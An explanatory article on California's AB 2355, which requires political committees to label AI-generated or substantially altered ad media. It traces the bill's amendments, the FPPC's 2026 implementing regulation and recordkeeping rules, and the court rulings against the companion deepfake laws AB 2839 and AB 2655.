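# California AB 2355: Disclosure of AI-Generated Content in Political Ads

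## How California came to require AI labels on political ads

California's AB 2355 requires political committees to label an ad if artificial intelligence generated or substantially altered its images, audio or video. The label reads, "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 17 September 2024, along with two tougher laws on deceptive election media.

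All three laws responded to deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic or altered media that show someone saying or doing something they did not. Legislative staff explained in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2355* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on the bill, that fakes used to be fairly easy to spot, but generative AI has made convincing ones cheap to produce.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2355* (2024) describes calls that between 5,000 and 20,000 New Hampshire residents received in January 2024, in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. In Slovakia in 2023, a fake recording of a candidate boasting about rigging the election spread days before the vote. Committee staff wrote that the audio "influenced" the election, but their only evidence was that it went viral and the candidate lost. Staff also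 cited Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign, which used AI to add fighter jets to a video, and a super PAC backing him, which ran an ad with an AI-generated speech by Donald Trump. These two examples are closer to what AB 2355 ended up covering, because it regulates campaigns and other political spenders rather than everyone able to make a fake.

### The law before 2024

California already regulated political ads in general and, separately, deepfakes of candidates.

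The general rules for political ads are in the Political Reform Act, the campaign finance and ethics law that voters passed by initiative in 1974. The Act requires certain ads to disclose who paid for them. Because it began as an initiative, the Legislature may amend it only to further its purposes and only with a two-thirds vote in each house. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) administers the Act and can order violators to stop, file missing documents or pay up to $5,000 per violation. In some cases it can also sue.

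Much of this falls on committees. A committee here is a person or group that raises or spends enough political money for Section 82013 of the Act to apply, such as a candidate's campaign organization, a political party or a group spending on a ballot measure.

In 2019, with the 2020 election approaching, the Legislature passed a deepfake law, AB 730, by Assemblymember Marc Berman. It barred anyone from distributing "materially deceptive" audio or visual media of a candidate within 60 days of an election. The ban applied only if the distributor acted with actual malice (roughly, knowing that the material was false or not caring whether it was) and intended to hurt the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. The media also had to seem authentic to a reasonable person and give that person a fundamentally different understanding than the original would have. Satire and parody were exempt, and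 a candidate who sued had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence.

A distributor could avoid AB 730's ban by adding a notice that the image, audio or video "has been manipulated." So California had a kind of deepfake label five years before AB 2355, but it served as a defense to a ban. AB 2355 contains no ban and lets a committee run the fake if it carries the label. The 2019 ban was temporary, and in 2022 lawmakers extended it to 1 January 2027.

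### A label for autofocus

Wendy Carrillo, a Democratic Assemblymember from Los Angeles, introduced AB 2355 on 12 February 2024. The first version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2355* (2024) would have changed the Elections Code, as AB 730 had, but its scope was much broader. It applied to any "person, committee, or other entity" that created, originally published or originally distributed a paid political ad containing media that AI had generated "in whole or in part." It covered ads about ballot measures as well as candidates, regardless of malice, intent or the date of the election.

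No agency was responsible for enforcing this version, but any registered voter could ask a superior court to block an unlabeled ad. Satire and parody were exempt, as were broadcasters who took money to air an ad. News outlets could show an unlabeled ad if they stated that AI might have generated it.

The phrase "in whole or in part" risked making the bill too broad. In the Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 2355* (2024), written for the bill's first hearing on 10 April, staff pointed out that Carrillo's definition of AI seemed to cover camera autofocus and the color, contrast and lighting corrections that smartphones make automatically. Virtually every campaign ad with a recent photograph might then need a label, and the photographer might not know that AI was involved.

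Staff doubted that such a label would help anyone. Voters might ignore a notice that appeared on everything, or they might believe it and distrust an ad that used AI only to adjust the lighting. I find no answer to this in Carrillo's statement for the hearing, which argued in general terms for labeling fabricated material.

Carrillo's office had modeled the bill on Michigan's House Bill 5141, but the Michigan law covers media generated wholly or "substantially" with AI, so minor edits probably fall outside it. Staff recommended the same limit for California, partly for a constitutional reason. A forced disclaimer burdens speech, and the state could defend one more easily if it applied only to material alterations.

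The Elections Committee passed the bill 7–1 with amendments. The amended text of 11 April replaced "in part" with "substantially" and excluded immaterial changes such as cropping, resizing, color edits and cosmetic adjustments. Using autofocus would therefore not require a label, but an ad made entirely with AI still needed one, no matter how artificial it looked.

Carrillo closed that gap a week later. Under the California Legislature's text of 18 April, wholly AI-made media needed a label only if it would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person, so an obvious cartoon would not need one. Altered media still needed a label only if the change would give a reasonable person a fundamentally different understanding than the original would. Both tests come from AB 730, a 2019 law that required media to meet both at once. AB 2355 instead applies the first to media that AI created and the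 second to media that AI altered.

### Who objected, and who came round

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the original bill because it would have required people who republished an ad to announce that AI "may have" generated it, even if they had not helped make it and did not know it was fake. EFF argued that the First Amendment requires the law to distinguish the makers of synthetic media from everyone else, and cited a federal appeals court decision against a Maryland law that imposed disclosure duties on online platforms. The 18 April amendments removed the "may have" notice. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had also opposed the bill unless Carrillo amended it.

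Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, supported AB 2355 from the start. It argued that a fake recording is harder to rebut than a false claim because the recording looks like proof. It also liked that the bill used a familiar remedy, since California already required labels on paid political ads, and that a written label did not depend on watermarking, which the group considered unreliable. The Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce later made the same case, in places word for word.

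When the Assembly privacy committee took up the bill on 23 April, its staff still saw a constitutional risk, mostly in how it would be enforced. They expected courts to judge the label requirement under intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law is narrowly tailored to a significant government interest. But they thought that letting voters sue to stop an ad would trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, under which a speech law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. They encouraged Carrillo to keep tightening the bill.

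### The move into the Political Reform Act

The largest change came on 11 June, after the bill had reached the Senate. The California Legislature's text of that date moved AB 2355 from the Elections Code to the Political Reform Act, as Government Code Section 84514. Only committees would now have to include the label. The FPPC would enforce the requirement, and voters could no longer sue, although the FPPC could still seek a court order to compel compliance. A violation would not be a misdemeanor.

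Carrillo wanted the agency that already enforces the rules on "who paid for this" notices to enforce the AI label requirement too. In *Assemblywoman Wendy Carrillo Celebrates Advancement of Proposal to Require Disclosure* (2024), her office described this as a better long-term solution than leaving the matter to the courts.

The June text also dropped the exemptions for broadcasters, news outlets and satire. The first two were largely unnecessary once the duty applied only to committees. The satire exemption could still have mattered, since a committee can pay for a parody, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis does not explain its removal.

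Industry groups that had asked for amendments in April were now satisfied. Boender, Lekas and Hoffman (2024), in *Joint Comment Letter for CA AB 2355*, wrote on behalf of three technology trade associations that the June changes ensured committees would disclose their use of AI while leaving room for beneficial uses. The Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition by its 2 July hearing. EFF and Chamber of Progress were no longer on record against the bill, though they may still have disliked it. Committee staff now saw "likely little concern" under the First Amendment, because the bill was narrow and prohibited no content.

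Lawmakers amended the bill again on 15 August and finalized the label. Earlier versions of the label named the medium, so "image" in the first three labels below would change to "audio" or "video" as needed.

| Version (2024) | Wording of the AI label | Who owed it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | "This image has been generated, in whole or in part, using artificial intelligence." | Any person, committee or other entity | Any registered voter, in court |
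| 11 April | "This image has been generated, in whole or substantially, using artificial intelligence." | Any person, committee or other entity | Any registered voter, in court |
| 18 April | "This image has been generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." | Any person, committee or other entity | Any registered voter, in court |
| 11 June | Same as 18 April | Committees | FPPC |
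| 15 August (final) | "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." | Committees | FPPC |

The final wording is shorter and describes the ad as a whole, without identifying which part AI made. The final text also places the label under the Act's existing format rules, alongside the notices about funders. It drops the requirement in earlier versions that the label stay on screen for the full length of a video.

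### Votes, signing and effective dates

AB 2355 passed every vote by a wide margin. Plural Policy's *AB 2355* (2024) records one no vote in each of the first three Assembly committees (7–1, 9–1 and 9–1) and none after that. The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill 13–0, and the full Assembly passed it 64–0 on 22 May, with the other 16 members absent or not voting. Three Senate committees then approved it 6–0, 11–0 and 7–0. The Senate passed the bill 40–0 on 27 August, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's amendments 75–0 the next day, completing its passage. Both final votes far exceeded the two-thirds majority that the Political Reform Act requires.

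Newsom signed AB 2355 on 17 September with two companion bills. AB 2655, by Berman, required large online platforms to remove or label deceptive, digitally altered election content during set periods around an election. AB 2839, by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, prohibited people from knowingly distributing election ads and other communications with materially deceptive content. A federal court later struck down both companion laws.

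In *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024), Carrillo said AB 2355 made California the first state to include AI under its campaign transparency rules. That is hard to reconcile with her office's account of the bill's origin, since the Michigan law she modeled it on already required AI disclaimers on political ads.

Pellerin had written AB 2839 as an urgency measure, so it took effect on signing, fewer than 50 days before the general election. *California Legislative Session Roundup* (Williams, 2024) gives 1 January 2025 as the effective date for the other two laws, and the California Fair Political Practices Commission's *Recent Changes to the Political Reform Act* (2025) confirms it for AB 2355. AB 2355's label requirement therefore did not apply to the November 2024 election, even though fakes from that election cycle had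 prompted the bill.

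## Who must label an ad, and what counts as AI-generated or substantially altered

AB 2355's main rules are in Section 84514 of the Government Code. Whether an ad needs the AI label depends on who put it out, what kind of media it contains, what AI did to that media and how an ordinary viewer would understand the result. An ad that meets every condition is a "qualified political advertisement."

### Who has to label

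California's *Government Code section 84514* requires a committee to label an AI-generated or substantially altered political ad if it creates, originally publishes or originally distributes the ad. According to the FPPC's *Campaign Advertising Requirements and Restrictions*, a person or entity becomes a committee by receiving $2,000 or more in a year for political purposes, by making independent expenditures of $1,000 or more on California candidates or ballot measures, or by contributing $10,000 or more to them.

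One person can therefore count as a committee. Someone who independently spends $1,000 on ads against a local bond measure must label any AI fakes in them, but someone who makes the same fake at home and posts it for free doesn't have to label it.

Under the law's wording, a supporter who shares a committee's ad has not "originally" published it, and neither has the website that hosts it. Section 84514 also leaves unchanged online services' rights and obligations under Section 230, the federal provision that shields them from most liability for what their users post.

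Campaigns for federal office fall outside the law too. An earlier version of the bill explicitly covered ads about federal candidates, but the final version does not mention them, and the FPPC's advertising rules concern state and local candidates and ballot measures. In an August 2026 Q&A with the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections*, FPPC Chair Adam Silver said the agency doesn't "really have the ability to regulate federal campaigns." A candidate for Congress can therefore run an ad without California's label even if a candidate for the State Assembly would have to label the same ad.

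### What AI has to have done

The labeling requirement applies only to images, audio and video, so a campaign can have AI write its slogans, its scripts or all the text of a mailer without adding a label.

The law defines AI broadly, as any "engineered or machine-based system," whatever its level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments." That probably includes a phone camera's autofocus as well as a video generator, so the definition does little to narrow the law. It does exclude fakes made without AI, so a convincing forgery that a designer assembles by hand needs no AI label.

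The main limit on the labeling requirement is the reasonable person test that Carrillo added in April 2024. Media made entirely with AI needs a label only if it would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person. Materially altered media needs one only if the change would give that person a fundamentally different understanding than the original would.

Immaterial changes are exempt, "including a cosmetic adjustment, color edit, cropped image, or resized image." *Adoption of Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401* (Bainbridge and Norton, 2026), a memo by two FPPC lawyers, treats these as bright-line exceptions. The statute is less clear, because it lists them as examples of immaterial changes. If a committee uses AI to crop a photo of a packed hall so that it seems to show three people, the committee could argue that cropping is exempt, and a critic could argue that this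 crop was material.

### How the label must appear

Under AB 2355, the label's format, like that of the notices about who paid for the ad, depends on the medium and the type of committee.

| Medium | Most committees | Candidates and parties, in most ads about candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Mailers and flyers | At least 10-point Arial type in a white box at the bottom, above the notices about funders | "Clear and conspicuous," with no set format |
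| Television | White text on a black background for at least 5 seconds, or 10 seconds if the ad runs longer than 30 | Text for at least 4 seconds |
| Radio | Spoken clearly at the beginning or end, in a similar pitch and tone to the rest of the ad; the notices must last at least 3 seconds | Spoken in the same way, with no minimum length |

The FPPC says candidates face lighter requirements because the public generally knows who is behind a candidate's own ads. That makes sense for funding notices, but it is a weaker reason for a lighter AI label, since knowing that a candidate paid for an ad does not help a viewer tell whether a voice in it is real.

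Voters may never see the label online. The FPPC's *Political Advertising Disclosures* (2025), a chart of the format rules, allows a committee posting from its own social media page to put the label on the page's header photo instead of on each post. People who see the post in a feed would miss the label, and even those who visit the page would not learn which posts contain AI media. A small banner ad can carry the words "Who funded this ad?" and a link to the full notices, without mentioning AI.

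The FPPC's companion chart for candidates and parties also exempts social media ads whose only cost is paid staff time, unless the account exists only for political advertising. The exemption predates cheap generative AI, and it may now allow a campaign employee to make a deepfake with a free tool and post it on the candidate's long-standing account without a label. Section 84514 contains no such exemption, but it relies on the format rules that do.

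### The 2026 regulation

For more than a year after the law took effect, committees had only the statute's wording to go by. Then the FPPC received complaints about unlabeled ads, and its lawyers proposed a regulation. Bainbridge and Norton argued that people could reasonably disagree about what the statute meant by "falsely appear" authentic and "fundamentally different understanding." They also noted that election deepfake laws in several other states, including Michigan and Oregon, expressly covered depictions of people saying or doing things they had not said or done, but Section 84514 did not.

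The commissioners adopted Regulation 18450.12 by a 4–0 vote on 20 August 2026. FPPC regulations normally take effect 30 days after filing with the Secretary of State, according to the FPPC's *Newly Adopted, Amended, or Repealed Regulations*. This one could therefore have applied to only the last weeks of the 2026 campaign.

Under the FPPC's *§ 18450.12. Artificial Intelligence Disclosure* (2026), media meets the reasonable person test if it does any of the following:

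1. It depicts an identifiable person saying or doing something that the person did not.
2. It contains a realistic depiction of something that did not exist, happen or look as shown.
3. It presents an identifiable person's appearance or voice in a way that differs materially from the unaltered media.

The regulation also keeps the duty to label in place when someone edits AI-generated media further without AI. The statute covers media "entirely created" with AI, so without this rule a committee might have added a caption to an AI image by hand and argued that the statute no longer applied. Visual media that is "obviously an animation or a cartoon" does not need a label.

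It took the FPPC three attempts to reach this wording.

| Subject | April draft | July draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media that AI entirely created | No further definition | Covered if it appears to be a genuine, realistic depiction of "any person, place, or thing" | Covered if it meets any of the three triggers |
| Media that AI altered | Covered if it shows someone saying or doing what they did not, or realistically shows something that did not occur | Same, but it must show the person "realistically" | Covered if it meets any of the three triggers |
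| Grammar and spelling tools | Exempt | Exempt | No mention |
| Cartoons | No mention | Exempt | Exempt if obvious |
| Later edits without AI | No mention | No mention | Label still required |

The FPPC's April draft clarified the test only for altered media. Bainbridge and Norton (2026) explained in *Prenotice Discussion, Proposed 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401* that the test for wholly AI-made media was already a "clear, bright-line rule." According to the FPPC's minutes of the May discussion of the draft, Commissioner Alf Brandt likewise stressed that an ad needs a label if AI made all of it and it appears authentic. Silver wanted more clarity for campaigns and asked for another discussion.

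The FPPC's 6 July draft defined the test for wholly AI-made media very broadly. A realistic picture of a classroom that does not exist would have needed a label, even as decoration in an ad about school funding. On 16 July, campaign consultants, election lawyers and a representative of a technology policy group discussed the rule with an FPPC committee. The FPPC's 10 August draft dropped the phrase "any person, place, or thing" and the exemption for grammar and spelling tools. The exemption was probably unnecessary, because AI-written text does not trigger the label. The commissioners adopted the August draft without changing its wording.

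### The FPPC's examples

At the August meeting, Zachary Norton, the FPPC lawyer who presented the rule, applied it to a series of hypothetical ads. Some appear in his slides, *Regulation 18450.12. Artificial Intelligence Disclosure*. Others came up in discussion, according to the FPPC's *Minutes of Hearing, Public Session* (2026).

Altered media needs a label only if the change gives viewers a fundamentally different understanding of the picture. A campaign that uses AI to make a minor change to a candidate's smile in a mailer therefore does not need a label. Norton added that a more dramatic change, such as making the candidate look enraged, terrified or confused, could require one.

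The altered ad on Norton's slide, titled "No Gas Stoves," needs a label. Its photograph shows a real rally, but AI has changed the supporters' signs. Viewers would judge what the crowd wanted from those signs, so the picture shows something that did not happen as depicted.

In one ad, an AI imitation of a candidate's voice says, "I voted to raise taxes five times." The candidate never said this, so the ad needs a label. It should need one even if the candidate did vote for five tax increases, because the first trigger concerns whether the person said the words.

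Silver asked whether a campaign must label an ad if an AI voice that listeners cannot identify reads the script. Norton answered that the voice alone does not require a label. The ad may need one if it presents the voice as belonging to an actual person, such as a local business owner, a tax law expert, or a neighbor giving a testimonial.

An AI-generated picture of a generic classroom in a school bond ad, or of the State Capitol in an Assembly candidate's ad, does not need a label by itself, because it isn't presented as a record of a particular event. An AI-generated image of the Capitol on fire does need one if the ad presents the fire as real. Captions and narration also matter, so the classroom picture might need a label if the ad named a local school and described the picture as a photograph of its crumbling walls.

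In Norton's slides for the May discussion, a genuine image needed no label even if AI had added text and a background. Under the final wording, whether it needs a label would presumably depend on the background. If AI moves a candidate from an office to the scene of a wildfire, for example, viewers could get a very different idea of what the candidate did.

### When nobody would be fooled

The examples are sensible, but some are hard to reconcile with the regulation's text. Suppose a committee runs a photorealistic AI video of the governor wrestling a grizzly bear on the Capitol steps. No reasonable person would think it authentic, so under Section 84514 it needs no label. Read literally, the regulation requires one, because the video shows an identifiable person doing something he did not do, and the regulation treats all such media as falsely appearing authentic. The exception for cartoons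 does not apply because the video looks real.

For altered media, the July draft required a depiction to be realistic, so someone could argue that a bear fight was not. The final version dropped "realistic" from the first trigger but kept it in the second. Read literally, the second trigger covers a generic AI picture of a classroom, because a picture of a room that never existed is a realistic depiction of "something that did not exist." Those words alone therefore don't support Norton's answer that the picture needs no label.

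At the August meeting, Brandt said the requirement applies only to deceptive AI media and that the FPPC must consider the ad as a whole. Silver agreed that the bill's history supported this reading. He said the requirement depends on whether the media, in the context of the whole ad, would mislead a reasonable person about its authenticity. Under that test, neither the bear fight nor the classroom needs a label.

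This is the better interpretation, because a regulation cannot expand the statute it interprets. But the commissioners put it in their discussion rather than in the regulation, where future commissioners and campaign lawyers would be more likely to look. It also fits wholly AI-made media better than altered media, because the statute does not mention authenticity for altered media. If a committee uses AI to put the governor in a clown suit in a real photograph, viewers may realize that the suit is fake and still see a fundamentally different picture. It is debatable whether that amounts to a "fundamentally different understanding," and AB 2355 has no satire exemption that would resolve the question.

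Silver also said that the committee's intent does not matter. A committee must label a misleading AI image even if it bought the image believing it was a photograph, but it need not label an obvious fake even if it meant to deceive voters. California's 2019 deepfake law, by contrast, required intent.

The commissioners' main practical argument for a narrow reading is that voters would learn nothing from a label that appeared on every ad. Legislative staff had raised the same concern about the original bill in 2024. Bainbridge and Norton warned that if ads with trivial AI edits all carried the label, its effect would be "inconsequential." Silver told Campaigns & Elections that voters might ignore the label, or conclude that AI was running campaigns' communications entirely. He also saw a danger in reading the law too narrowly, because voters could lose trust in an ethics agency that let campaigns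 withhold information.

The argument is plausible, but neither Silver nor the memo cites evidence that frequent labels lose their effect. The regulation's wording could also encourage the frequent labeling the FPPC wants to avoid, because a cautious lawyer who reads it without the minutes might tell a client to label both the bear fight and the classroom.

### Keeping the original files

The FPPC may need to see an original photograph to judge whether AI materially changed it, so on 20 August the commissioners also amended Regulation 18401, which covers campaign records. The FPPC's *§ 18401. Required Recordkeeping for Chapters 4 & 5* (2026) now expressly requires committees to keep a full and accurate copy of every ad they authorize and pay for. A committee that gives an authentic image, recording or video to an AI system to make media for a qualified political advertisement must also keep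 that source file. Committees must generally keep these records for four years after filing the related campaign statement.

The FPPC's *Amend 18401* (2026), the July draft, required only "a copy of the authentic media used." The final rule requires the copy to be in the same format and condition as when the committee gave the file to the AI system, including any metadata (information such as the file's author and how it was made).

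Ken Wang of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a project of the advocacy group California Common Cause, objected to the word "metadata." In a comment on the FPPC's *Adoption of Proposed Regulation 18450.12 and Amendments to Regulation 18401* (2026), Wang suggested "provenance data," a term from the California AI Transparency Act. Provenance data helps verify where digital content came from, whether it is authentic and how it has been modified. It can be in the metadata or embedded in the content itself. Wang argued that "provenance data" was the broader term and that metadata is easier to manipulate.

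The commissioners kept "metadata" after Silver read a dictionary definition and noted that a group of political attorneys had raised no concerns about the word. Wang was right that metadata doesn't include some provenance data, such as a watermark hidden in an image's pixels. But changing the wording might have made little difference, because a committee that keeps the whole file in its original condition also keeps the watermark.

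A bigger weakness is that the duty to keep source files applies only to ads that need the label. A campaign that decides its edit was too minor to need a label may also decide that it can delete the original, which is the file the FPPC would most want to see if someone complained. The rule also does not require committees to keep their AI prompts, so a campaign that creates a fake from a text description alone must keep the finished ad but doesn't have to keep any record of how it made it.

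## Why AB 2839 and AB 2655 were struck down while AB 2355 stands

AB 2839's ban on distributing deceptive election media and AB 2655's duties for large online platforms both went further than AB 2355's label.

AB 2839 and AB 2655 both covered "materially deceptive content," meaning digital audio or visual media that would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record. This definition resembles AB 2355's test for media made entirely with AI, but it also covers fakes made without AI. Unlike AB 2355, the two laws also required that the content be likely to harm a candidate or to falsely undermine confidence in an election. AB 2839's ban applied only from 120 days before an election (The Washington Times, 2025), whereas AB 2355 applies all year.

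| | AB 2355 | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Label the ad | Do not distribute the content | Remove or label the content, and let users report it |
| Who must comply | Committees | Almost anyone | Large online platforms |
| Content | AI media that meets the reasonable person test | Materially deceptive content likely to harm a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in an election | Similar to AB 2839 |
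| Period | All year | From 120 days before an election | Set periods before and after an election |
| Who can enforce it | FPPC | The government and anyone who receives the content | Candidates, elected officials and government lawyers |
| Satire | No exception | Allowed with a disclaimer | Exempt |

### The Harris parody

On 26 July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan," released a mock campaign ad for Vice President Kamala Harris. In it, an AI imitation of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire." Kohls labeled the video a parody, and Elon Musk reposted it on X. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that it "should be illegal." On 17 September he posted that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal in the state of California." The law firm Cahill (2026) quotes both posts in an appeal brief for Musk's company X Corp.

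Kohls sued California's attorney general and secretary of state that same day, minutes after the signing according to the *Kohls v. Bonta* case page of his lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. He challenged AB 2839 and AB 2655 but had little reason to challenge AB 2355. He was presumably not a committee, and his video concerned a federal race, so it would not have needed California's AI label.

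On 2 October 2024, 15 days after AB 2839 took effect, Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in Sacramento issued a preliminary injunction against it. He left one small part of the law in force, a disclaimer rule for audio-only media, which survived for almost 11 months. The docket summary in Pollard's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) shows this exception, but Kohls's lawyers describe the order as blocking the law.

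The satire site The Babylon Bee and the humorist Kelly Chang Rickert also sued at the end of September. X Corp. and the video platform Rumble followed in November, and the state agreed to hold off enforcing AB 2655 while the cases went on.

### AB 2655 and Section 230

Mendez ruled from the bench on 5 August 2025 that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, which bars states from treating an online service as the publisher of its users' posts. He therefore did not need to decide the First Amendment question. It was clear that X Corp. and Rumble were online services and that their users had posted the material, so the only dispute was whether AB 2655 treated the companies as publishers.

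Mendez held that AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers, because taking content down is something publishers do and labeling a post is similar to editing it. The duty to give users a way to report content depended on the removal and labeling duties, so it failed with them. He also found that the reporting duty violated a separate part of Section 230, which protects services that provide tools for filtering objectionable material, because a platform could face a lawsuit if the government considered its reporting tool inadequate.

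The deadlines added to the burden, since a platform had 36 hours to answer a report and 72 hours to remove or label the content if the law covered it. Someone could sue a platform for removing too little but not for removing too much, so deleting anything doubtful was the safe course. Mendez thought compliance would be nearly impossible because a platform would have to know what at least 866 candidates in the 2026 cycle, and possibly several hundred thousand elected officials nationwide, had or had not said.

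The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), dated 20 August, bars the state from enforcing the law against X Corp. and Rumble. It also declares that Section 230 overrides AB 2655 for any "interactive computer service," the federal term for platforms like theirs. The court did not decide the companies' First Amendment claims.

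The state then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any such service, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), that agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment. The agreement came after the ruling, so Kohls's lawyers have the order wrong when they write that the court did not address AB 2655 because the state had already agreed not to enforce it.

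None of this threatens AB 2355, because a committee cannot use Section 230 to avoid responsibility for its own ad.

### AB 2839 and the First Amendment

The ruling on AB 2839 matters more for AB 2355 because it concerns people's own speech. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, decided on 29 August 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, Mendez first found that the law was content-based because it applied only to certain subjects, such as candidates and voting equipment, and only to media that was false in a particular way. It also discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. Finally, it discriminated by speaker, because broadcasters, and candidates who faked themselves, could run deceptive media with a disclaimer, while most other people could not run it at all.

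California argued that AB 2839 resembled defamation and fraud law, where the First Amendment gives speakers less protection. Mendez disagreed, because AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely" and covered damage to a candidate's "electoral prospects" as well as to reputation. Fraud also requires that someone rely on the lie and be harmed as a result, but AB 2839 did not. He was most troubled that any recipient of a fake could seek damages, even from someone who had only republished it. He wrote that this allowed almost anyone "to act as a censorship czar."

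He therefore applied strict scrutiny, which both sides accepted as the minimum standard for AB 2839. Mendez found that California met the first half of that test because deepfakes threaten elections and the state has a compelling interest in regulating them. He cited the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire and the state's expert. The evidence was weaker than that finding suggests. The challengers' appeal brief, Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), quotes the same expert conceding that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers "is limited."

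California lost on the second half, which required the state to use the least restrictive means. Mendez pointed out that people harmed by fakes can already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. The state could also have passed a narrower law, such as one limited to lies about when and where to vote, or one letting only the harmed candidate sue. It could have relied on fact-checking and counterspeech, including X's Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts. The state's expert said that fakes spread too fast for governments to counteract. This is a fair point about a fake released two days before an election, when a defamation suit would come too late. But the state had to prove that the alternatives would fail, and Mendez found no substantial evidence that they would.

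California also argued that AB 2839 should stand if its lawful uses outnumbered its unlawful ones. Mendez rejected this argument, reasoning that a law that discriminates by viewpoint does so every time it applies.

AB 2839 was also too vague. A satirical AI video of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's base and alienate other voters, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm the candidate's prospects. At the hearing, the state's own lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris parody.

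### A label that would "kill the joke"

As a fallback, California argued that AB 2839 did not ban satire, because a satirist could post a fake and label it as manipulated "for purposes of satire or parody." The state compared this label to the notices that campaign finance law requires, which courts review more leniently.

Mendez rejected the comparison. In his view, any words the government forces on satirists interfere with their creative expression, and he concluded that a mandatory disclaimer for parody "would kill the joke." He also believed that a law compelling noncommercial speech must pass strict scrutiny, even if it only promotes transparency. The notice had to be so large that it would often fill the whole screen.

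The state offered to drop the font-size rule to save the disclaimer. Mendez refused because the remaining law would have required labels on satire but not on more harmful fakes that were not satire. He also struck down the audio-only rule, which he had left in place in 2024, because it now applied only to candidates portraying themselves. He wrote that California had shown no special interest in labeling satire or candidates' portrayals of themselves, and had not required labels for deceptive media "as a general matter."

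All of AB 2839 therefore failed under the First and Fourteenth Amendments and the California Constitution. But the injunction only stops the attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing the law against Kohls, Rickert and The Babylon Bee. Other defendants could cite the opinion, but the injunction does not directly protect them.

### The appeal

California appealed the ruling against AB 2655 to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 19 September 2025. All three questions in Alliance Defending Freedom's brief concern that law, and the brief identifies the judgment and order of 20 and 28 August as the basis of the appeal. California therefore appears not to have appealed the ruling against AB 2839.

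The state filed its opening brief on 12 January 2026, and the challengers answered on 11 March. California argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers, because it leaves them no editorial choice about content that the law covers. X Corp. replies that platforms must first use considerable judgment to decide whether the law covers a post. In August 2026, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute listed the March briefs as the latest step in the case.

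If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Mendez about Section 230, its decision will have little bearing on AB 2355. But Alliance Defending Freedom has also asked the judges to uphold the result on First Amendment grounds, partly because AB 2655 forces platforms to add labels. A ruling on that point could affect AB 2355, although labeling someone else's post is a different burden from labeling one's own ad.

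### Would AB 2355 survive a challenge?

No court has upheld AB 2355, because nobody has challenged it. FPPC staff have offered only a presumption about why nobody has. The usual case for the law makes three claims, each partly true: it bans nothing, it binds only committees, and it resembles the "paid for by" notices that courts have long accepted.

AB 2355 lets a committee run any fake that carries the label. But AB 2839 also allowed satire with a label, and Mendez still held that rule unconstitutional. The size of the label will matter, because AB 2839's notice could fill the screen, whereas AB 2355 adds a short sentence to notices that most ads must already carry. A court would probably see that as a much lighter burden. It is still a burden, because a notice that an ad used AI may make viewers doubt the message in a way that a donor's name does not.

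Limiting AB 2355 to committees avoids one of AB 2839's worst features. The FPPC enforces the label, so a hostile voter cannot sue a committee over every ad. Committees also already follow detailed advertising rules. But the limit treats speakers differently, even though an unpaid blogger's deepfake could deceive voters just as well as a committee's. That distinction makes sense for a funding notice, which is about the people spending the money. It is harder to defend for a label meant to warn people about fakes, and Mendez faulted AB 2839 for a similar gap.

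The comparison with "paid for by" notices is important because courts have reviewed such disclosure rules under "exacting scrutiny," which requires a substantial relation between the rule and a sufficiently important government interest. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court applied this test and upheld a rule that certain ads identify who was responsible for them, though it struck down limits on corporate political spending. The Ninth Circuit used the same test in *No on E v. Chiu* (2023), when it refused to block a San Francisco rule requiring some ads to name the donors behind a committee's donors.

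Both cases were about who pays for political speech. AB 2355's label is about how the speech was made, and no rule of constitutional law requires courts to treat the two alike. The state's best answer is that knowing either one helps voters judge an ad. Mendez's finding that California has a compelling interest in regulating deepfakes would help the state, since exacting scrutiny requires less than a compelling interest.

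A challenger to AB 2355 would cite the judge's statement that compelled transparency outside commercial speech always gets strict scrutiny. I think this is one of the weaker parts of the opinion. The precedents he cited involved licensing notices, professional fundraisers and reports by social media companies, not campaign ads. He quoted *Citizens United* on distrust of government but did not discuss its ruling on disclaimers. Another judge would be bound by the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit, but not by his opinion.

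If a court applied strict scrutiny, AB 2355 would be vulnerable, because the state would again have to show that fact-checking and counterspeech were not enough.

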